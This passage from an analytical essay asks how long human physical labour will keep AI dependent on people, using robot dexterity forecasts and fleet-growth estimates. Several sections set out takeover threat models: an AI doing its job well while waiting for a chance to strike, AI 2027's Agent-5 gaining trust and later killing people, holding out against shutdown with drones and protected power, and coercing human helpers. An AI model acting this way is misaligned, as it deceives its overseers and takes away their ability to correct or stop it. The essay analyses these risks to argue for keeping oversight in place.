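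Ukraine's experience gives some support to both views. Its drone workshops show that making a powerful weapon no longer requires a huge factory, but the workshops have government contracts and buy parts in enormous quantities. An AI that tried to do the same in secret would have to explain its orders for millions of motors and batteries to suppliers, customs officers and tax authorities.

Lee's reply is convincing if an AI builds an army without a government's help. It is weaker if the AI runs part of a government's weapons production, because the factories would already have permits and the workers would expect to make weapons.

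### Force needs less dexterity than work

A machine without fingers, such as an FPV drone, can still kill people. Keeping a power station running takes thousands of different repairs, but a few hits on the right equipment might cut off its electricity. An AI could also do harm without robots, by attacking computer systems or helping people make biological weapons.

Violence can't replace the human work an AI depends on. Drones still need ground crews, and a stock of captured drones would soon run out. Even after winning a battle, an AI would soon be in serious trouble if it had lost its electricians.

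Force might help an AI more as a threat than as a way to defeat every army in the world. Karnofsky suggests that an AI with a protected base could become destructive enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many fairly small countries. It would still need electricity and spare parts, which it would have to trade for or force people to provide.

### Waiting for people to build the robots

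The most serious problem for the dependence argument is that an AI could wait for people to build the robots it needs, if people already want them. Fortune reports that the American energy sector needs 500,000 more workers by 2030, and that humanoid robots might have to fill part of the gap. People would buy those robots to maintain the electricity supply, but the robots would also reduce AI's dependence on human electricians.

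Karnofsky compares hostile AIs to people planning a revolution, who mostly wait to attack until they have a real chance of success. Meanwhile, the AIs would do their jobs well, and companies would give them more computers, robots and responsibility.

*AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings. In one, an AI called Agent-5 could perhaps attempt a coup in late 2027 but decides against it because people could still "pull the plug". It wins the government's trust instead. In 2028 it manages workers in special economic zones through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and by the end of the year these zones produce a million robots a month. The United States and China both want the robots for their arms race. The AI's successor kills people only in 2030, when the robot economy no longer needs them. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since moved their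 dates later, to 2034 for superintelligence, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

The story can't show that these events are likely, but it illustrates how an AI could depend on people for years without being safe. It also shows why waiting is risky for the AI. Researchers in the story find signs that Agent-5's predecessor is working against them, and a committee votes only 6 to 4 to keep using it. A real AI that waited might lose such a vote, or its developers might retrain it or replace it with a model that has different goals. A shortage of robots is useful because it gives people more time to notice and correct a problem.

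A shortage of capable robots protects people less if they become unable to manage without AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a loss of control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". Companies replace managers with AI to keep up with competitors, workers lose the skills to take over again, and removing AI from the armed forces would leave a country open to attack. AI would still need people at that point, but a government might be unwilling to switch off the data centres even if it knew it could, because food deliveries and air defence would stop as well.

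Lee recommends not putting AI in charge of weapons or essential infrastructure. Some of his readers would go further. One proposed banning robots with human-level dexterity, and another would allow repair robots only under an on-site operator controlling at most ten of them. The first reader objected that inspectors could see what a robot's hands can do but would struggle to detect a hidden internet connection. Either rule would preserve human leverage at a large economic cost, and a country that needs half a million more energy workers would be tempted to break it.

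### Three thresholds

People who disagree about whether AI "has enough robots" often mean different things by "enough". An AI could have enough machines to cause great harm, to resist being shut down, or to keep an economy going without people. Each depends on different counts.

| Enough machines to | Most relevant counts | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Do serious harm | Armed drones in stock, and the share that an AI could control | Factories make over a million FPV drones a month, but most have human pilots |
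| Resist being shut down | Drone production, ground robots, protected power supplies and human allies | Ukraine contracted 22,000 ground robots in seven months, but people load, charge and repair them |
| Keep an economy going without people | Labour equivalent, dexterity, reliability and production across all industries | Fewer than 60,000 humanoids shipped, and the best policy in a physical test succeeded in 12.8% of trials |

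The world already has enough machines to do serious harm. The main obstacle for an AI is gaining control of them, so cybersecurity and the spread of self-steering drones matter more here than the number of humanoid robots.

Resisting shutdown is the hardest threshold to measure because it depends on what people are prepared to do. An AI might need very few robots if it had many loyal human allies or copies of itself in several countries, but it would need many if it were in a single data centre with the army outside and the power cut. Even then, it wouldn't need to make chips, since most of its existing ones would last for years. With a protected power supply, some spare parts and a steady supply of drones, it might hold out for months.

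Cotra has defined the last threshold most clearly, as a "completely self-sufficient AI population". Such a population could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if everyone suddenly died. It would have to maintain its power supply, mine quartz, turn it into chips and build new data centres. The robots for this work must already be in place. If people were still doing all the grid repairs when they died, even a very capable AI might not be able to build robots before the power failed.

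An AI would have to cross this last threshold before it could kill everyone and survive. But Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while people still did important physical jobs. Human rulers have always depended on other people's labour, and this often didn't stop them from ruling.

The number of people an AI needs would then be a better measure than whether it needs people at all. Cotra argues that the difference between a million, 100,000 and 1,000 people matters a great deal, because an AI might find or coerce a thousand helpers much more easily than a million. Lee doubts that the number will fall to the thousands while robots still need help with many scattered jobs. If he is right, an AI would have to keep the cooperation of a large part of society, and somebody would probably refuse or warn others.

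### When states no longer need workers and soldiers

Machines could also weaken most people's position without any AI disobeying orders. Binder argues that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has helped keep governments accountable. If machines produced the state's revenue and fought its wars, citizens would lose that influence. He compares such a state to a petrostate, whose rulers live on oil revenue and can ignore their people. A small country with automated industry could also field far more firepower than a populous one without it, so a large population would no longer make a state strong.

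*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes the same comparison and adds that such a state would have less need to make democratic concessions and would lose less by taking away civil liberties. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes too far when it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where oil money pays for extensive public services. Those two countries better support a narrower claim, that a government can keep its people fairly comfortable while giving them little say. Norway is also rich in oil and remains a democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. The effect of automation may therefore depend heavily on the institutions a country already has.

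Soldiers also matter because they can refuse orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers. Autonomous weapons could instead obey one person or a small group. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI could ever allow for human disobedience, and suggests that countries might want their adversaries to keep people in control of weapons.

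This loss of influence could begin well before robots can do most physical work. A government could replace tax officials and drone pilots with software while it still needed human plumbers. Citizens keep much of their leverage for now, because drone armies depend on thousands of people on the ground and most governments rely heavily on taxes from people's work. But if a ruler needed only a few loyal technicians to keep an automated army running, nearly everyone else would lose the power to refuse orders, even though humans would still be giving them.

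## How long could the human physical advantage last?

People will keep doing most of the world's physical work until robots are dexterous enough to take it over, new factories open to build them, and there are enough of them to do the work. These steps can overlap. Tesla, for example, has installed most of a production line for a million robots a year while its engineers are still struggling with the robot's hand.

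### When will robots be dexterous enough?

Forecasts run from about 2030 to after 2040, depending largely on the task. Denain and Rivière released their production study with a series of ten questions on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. The forecaster who announced the series, exmateriae, also asks in *Questions by exmateriae* when general-purpose robots will be able to build a small house on their own. In early December 2026, the 16 people who had answered expected this in August 2032.

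Robots should be able to assemble a computer sooner. In June 2026, 19 people answering the Metaculus question *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* expected this to happen in August 2030. They thought standardised parts could bring the date forward, and the need to handle several components at once with millimetre precision could delay it.

It may be much longer before robots can do work that involves people. In October 2025, the forecast on a Metaculus (2024) question opened in June 2024 was that a robot would be able to change a nappy in July 2041. The forecast for a reliable general household robot was August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038. Some of the nine-year difference is probably due to the greater risk of hurting someone when changing a nappy.

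Forecasters have also become more optimistic about cheap robots. In October 2025, they gave a 45% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026, the Metaculus forecast was 74%.

None of these questions has been settled, so the forecasters have no track record on them yet. The groups answering are also small. An early test will be the question of when a machine can match a kindergarten child at building with Lego. In October 2025, 219 forecasters expected this to happen by the end of March 2027.

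In 2018, Rodney Brooks predicted that dexterous robot hands would become generally available between 2030 and 2040, adding "I hope!" to the later date. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) also predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He reports that suction grippers have become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles since 2018, but that hands with fingers have improved very slowly and machine learning hasn't sped up their improvement.

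By Brooks's own scoring, his predictions have held up well, and his errors have mostly been too optimistic. In July 2026, he declared two of his robot predictions correct ahead of their 2028 date (Brooks, 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). He had predicted that before 2028 no company would deploy a robot that could help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, or one that could carry a parcel from a van into a house.

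That record is less impressive than it sounds, because in most of his robot predictions he claims only that something won't happen before a certain year, and those come true even if it never happens. Predictions that something will happen by a certain year are a stricter test, and some of his have been too early. He expected space companies to fly tourists on suborbital trips more than once a week by 2026, and now accepts that they won't. If he is equally optimistic about hands, even 2040 is too early. But he has also underestimated robots, as with Holson's household tasks.

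Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who wrote *AI 2027*, now mainly forecast software. After moving their dates later, they moved them earlier again in 2026. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo forecast when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. He moved the date from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI is progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

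The update gives no dates for robots, but we can estimate them by slowing the scenario's timeline to the same 70% to 90% of its original pace. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and has factories making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. At the slower pace, they would reach that rate between mid-2029 and August 2030. In the third quarter of 2026, companies shipped humanoids at a rate of only about 64,000 a year, so production would have to grow almost 190-fold in less than four years. Real robot production is therefore probably much further behind the scenario than software is.

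Expert surveys are of limited help here. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert sees an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100 and, if it comes, expects it in 2050. But the institute defines it as AI that outperforms strong professionals at non-physical tasks, so the survey leaves out manual work. In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would be able to wire a new house. Their median forecast was about 2040, some ten years before they expected AI to solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But in November 2026 the Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude, and no robot can yet wire a house. The researchers got the order wrong, though their date for the wiring could still be right.

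In their Asterisk debate, Cotra and Lee forecast when AI could keep itself going without people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, or by about 2036. Lee's median is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra believes that robots mainly lack good control, and that smarter AI and training on physical tasks will provide it. Lee's view comes partly from an earlier mistake. Six years before the debate, he reported on small delivery robots that drove along pavements at four miles an hour, and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot, but they still aren't everywhere, even though Lee doesn't think they needed any major breakthrough. Cotra has made the opposite mistake about software. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra writes that a January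 forecast of AI's progress on software tasks already looked clearly too conservative by early March. Both lessons could be right, since software can improve quickly even if robots spread slowly.

The early 2030s seem a reasonable guess for when robots will be able to do much of the work in which mistakes have minor consequences. Robots that can care for people, or make repairs where a mistake is dangerous, could easily take until 2040 or later.

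### From ten million robots to a billion

The second wait is the shortest, since a new factory takes about six months to build in China and two years or more in the West. If companies build the factories before the robots are dexterous, this wait could disappear.

The third wait depends on how fast the fleet grows. If a fleet starts with *N*₀ robots and doubles every *D* years, the time it takes to reach *N* is

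*T* = *D* × log₂(*N* / *N*₀)

If the number of humanoids built so far keeps doubling every eight months, the world might have 10 million of them in 2031. Growing from 10 million to a billion, a hundredfold increase, would take 6.6 doublings.

| Growth of the fleet | Time from 10 million to a billion |
|---|---|
| One doubling a year | 6.6 years |
| One doubling every two years | 13 years |
| One doubling every eight years, like industrial robots today | 53 years |
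| A constant 10 million robots a year | 99 years, if none ever wears out |

At a constant production rate of 10 million robots a year, the fleet would never reach a billion if each robot lasted five years, as Agility assumes for Digit. It would stop growing at 50 million, when as many robots would wear out each year as the factories made.

Brooks (2026) would expect a timeline near the slow end of the table. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* argues that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, that hardware takes longer, and that technologies have needed more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. In 1987, Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway. Almost 40 years later, Waymo has permission to operate about 4,000 cars in San Francisco, a tiny share of the cars in the city. When a reader suggested that such cycles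 were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had made the same mistake about every earlier technology.

His January scorecard includes a faster example, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total number of launches grew by 38% a year for eight years. That rate surprised him, and he calls it very high for any complex technology. At 38% a year, a fleet of 10 million robots would reach a billion in about 14 years. Brooks's examples also come from a world in which people had to build and install everything, so they would be a poorer guide if robots could do that work.

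Kokotajlo's guess of a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence is much faster than the fastest case in the table. If production rose by the same amount each month until it reached that rate after a year, the fleet would pass a billion in about a year and a half. He called his numbers wild guesses, and they assume that governments waive the usual rules.

Even one doubling a year would be difficult. In the final year, factories would have to make half a billion robots, which would need about 1,000 times as many planetary gearboxes as the world now makes.

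The next table combines the three waits. It assumes that factories take one year to open and that the fleet has 10 million robots when they do.

| Case | Assumption that drives the result | Adequate dexterity | Growth to a billion | A billion robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow dexterity | Good hands arrive only at Brooks's latest date | 2040 | 13 years | about 2054 |
| Human-managed growth | People run the factories, and the fleet doubles every two years | 2032 | 13 years | about 2046 |
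| Self-sustaining growth | Robots build the factories, and the fleet doubles every year | 2032 | 6.6 years | about 2040 |

The first two cases differ only in when robots become dexterous, and the last two only in the speed of growth. The growth rates are round numbers. People might be able to sustain yearly doubling for some time without robots doing the building, because robots would still be a small part of industry. The self-sustaining case assumes that robots can build factories as soon as they are dexterous, although Binder expects the first doubling of a fully automated economy to take several years.

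### Which assumptions matter most?

The next table changes one input at a time in the human-managed case and shows how far the final date moves.

| Input | Range | Change in the final date |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the fleet | 1 year to 33 months (the recent trend for drone production) | 12 years |
| Date of adequate dexterity | 2029 to 2040 | 11 years |
| Size of fleet needed | 100 million to a billion | 7 years |
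| Time to open factories | 6 months to 3 years | 2.5 years |

The doubling time and the date of dexterity affect the answer about equally, but the date of dexterity is much less certain. Doubling times have precedents in drones, tanks and solar panels, and anyone can check them against each year's production. Nobody has a comparable measure of how fast robot hands are improving, and the date could be well after 2040. Lee suspects that steel and plastic hands may never fully match human hands, which heal after a cut, or that matching them may take a new kind of technology and decades of work.

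It also isn't clear how much dexterity robots need. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit them, for instance with bigger knobs. Companies might then start replacing workers years before anyone builds a good robotic hand, so Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would change his mind even if the robots weren't very good. Cotra would expect a later date if general-purpose robot control stopped improving over the next few years.

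The answer also depends on the choice of a billion robots. If each replaced one worker, they would do the work of about a quarter of the world's labour force. An AI that only had to keep its own power stations and chip factories running would need far fewer. By the rough estimate in the previous section, fewer than 2 million ideal robots might replace the people who do that physical work today. A fleet of 10 million would then be large enough, so there would be no third wait.

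The inputs also affect one another, which changing one at a time doesn't show. Much smarter AI could make robots dexterous sooner, design better factories and speed up growth, so all three waits might be short.

### Would a longer wait make the change faster?

If robots take longer to become dexterous, the human physical advantage could end sooner after they do, because better AI and more machines would be ready by then. Forethought, a research group, expects AI to automate desk work first, because thinking tasks in important fields such as AI research are less varied, companies have more data on how people do them, and they don't involve the complications of the physical world. Forethought also estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that rate, if dexterity arrived in 2040 instead of 2032, the computing needed to control a robot would cost about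 one-sixteenth as much.

The larger effect would come from robots and factories that already existed. Suppose companies buy robots for simple jobs long before the robots are dexterous, and the fleet doubles every two years from 10 million in 2033 to about 113 million in 2040. If good control software that the existing hardware can use then arrives, and the fleet starts to double every year, it reaches a billion 3.1 years later, in 2043.

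In the self-sustaining case, dexterity came in 2032 and a billion robots in about 2040. Delaying dexterity by eight years therefore delays the billionth robot by only about three and a half years, and shortens the time between the two from almost eight years to about three. The arrival of dexterity would also be more abrupt, since an update could make many of the 113 million robots more capable at once.

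This depends on people buying robots that can't yet do much. If the fleet were still only 10 million robots in 2040 and new factories still took a year to open, the billionth robot would arrive eight years later than in the self-sustaining case, and only better AI would speed anything up. Many robots sold before 2040 would also have worn out by then, or would lack useful hands.

Investors have so far been more patient than some sceptics expected. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* explains why it was wrong to forecast that investment would trail off. Investment rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025, even though companies hadn't found many productive uses for humanoids. By early December, 31 people had answered a question from exmateriae about whether some organisation or state would launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before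 2031, and they put the chance at 80%. If they are right, a large stock of machines and factories could well exist before the software to make good use of them.

A lag also gives people time to make AI safer. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project argues for slowing down because very fast progress vastly increases the risk. The project wants a treaty, much like an arms-control agreement, to slow the race between AI developers while research on aligning and controlling AI continues. In the project's *AI 2040*, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

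A shortage of capable robots would provide some of that time without a treaty. For several years, researchers could study very capable AI systems that still depended on people for electricity and repairs. They could test ways of controlling these systems while people could still switch them off, which is better than having to get everything right before strong AI exists. But the shortage would limit only AI's physical power, and researchers would still have to try to keep up with improving software.

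More time alone wouldn't be enough, either. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments follow the plan. The plan also allows very fast change. Countries use tradable limits on computing power to hold growth to one doubling a year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs. A robot fleet growing at that limit would still go from 10 million to a billion in under seven years.

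The lag in dexterity is probably worth having, because even in the fast example it delays the billionth robot. But most of the extra time comes before robots are dexterous, when the danger is easiest to ignore. If governments wait until capable robots are multiplying, they may have three years left instead of eight. It would be safer to decide, while most robots are still clumsy, who may update and command large fleets.
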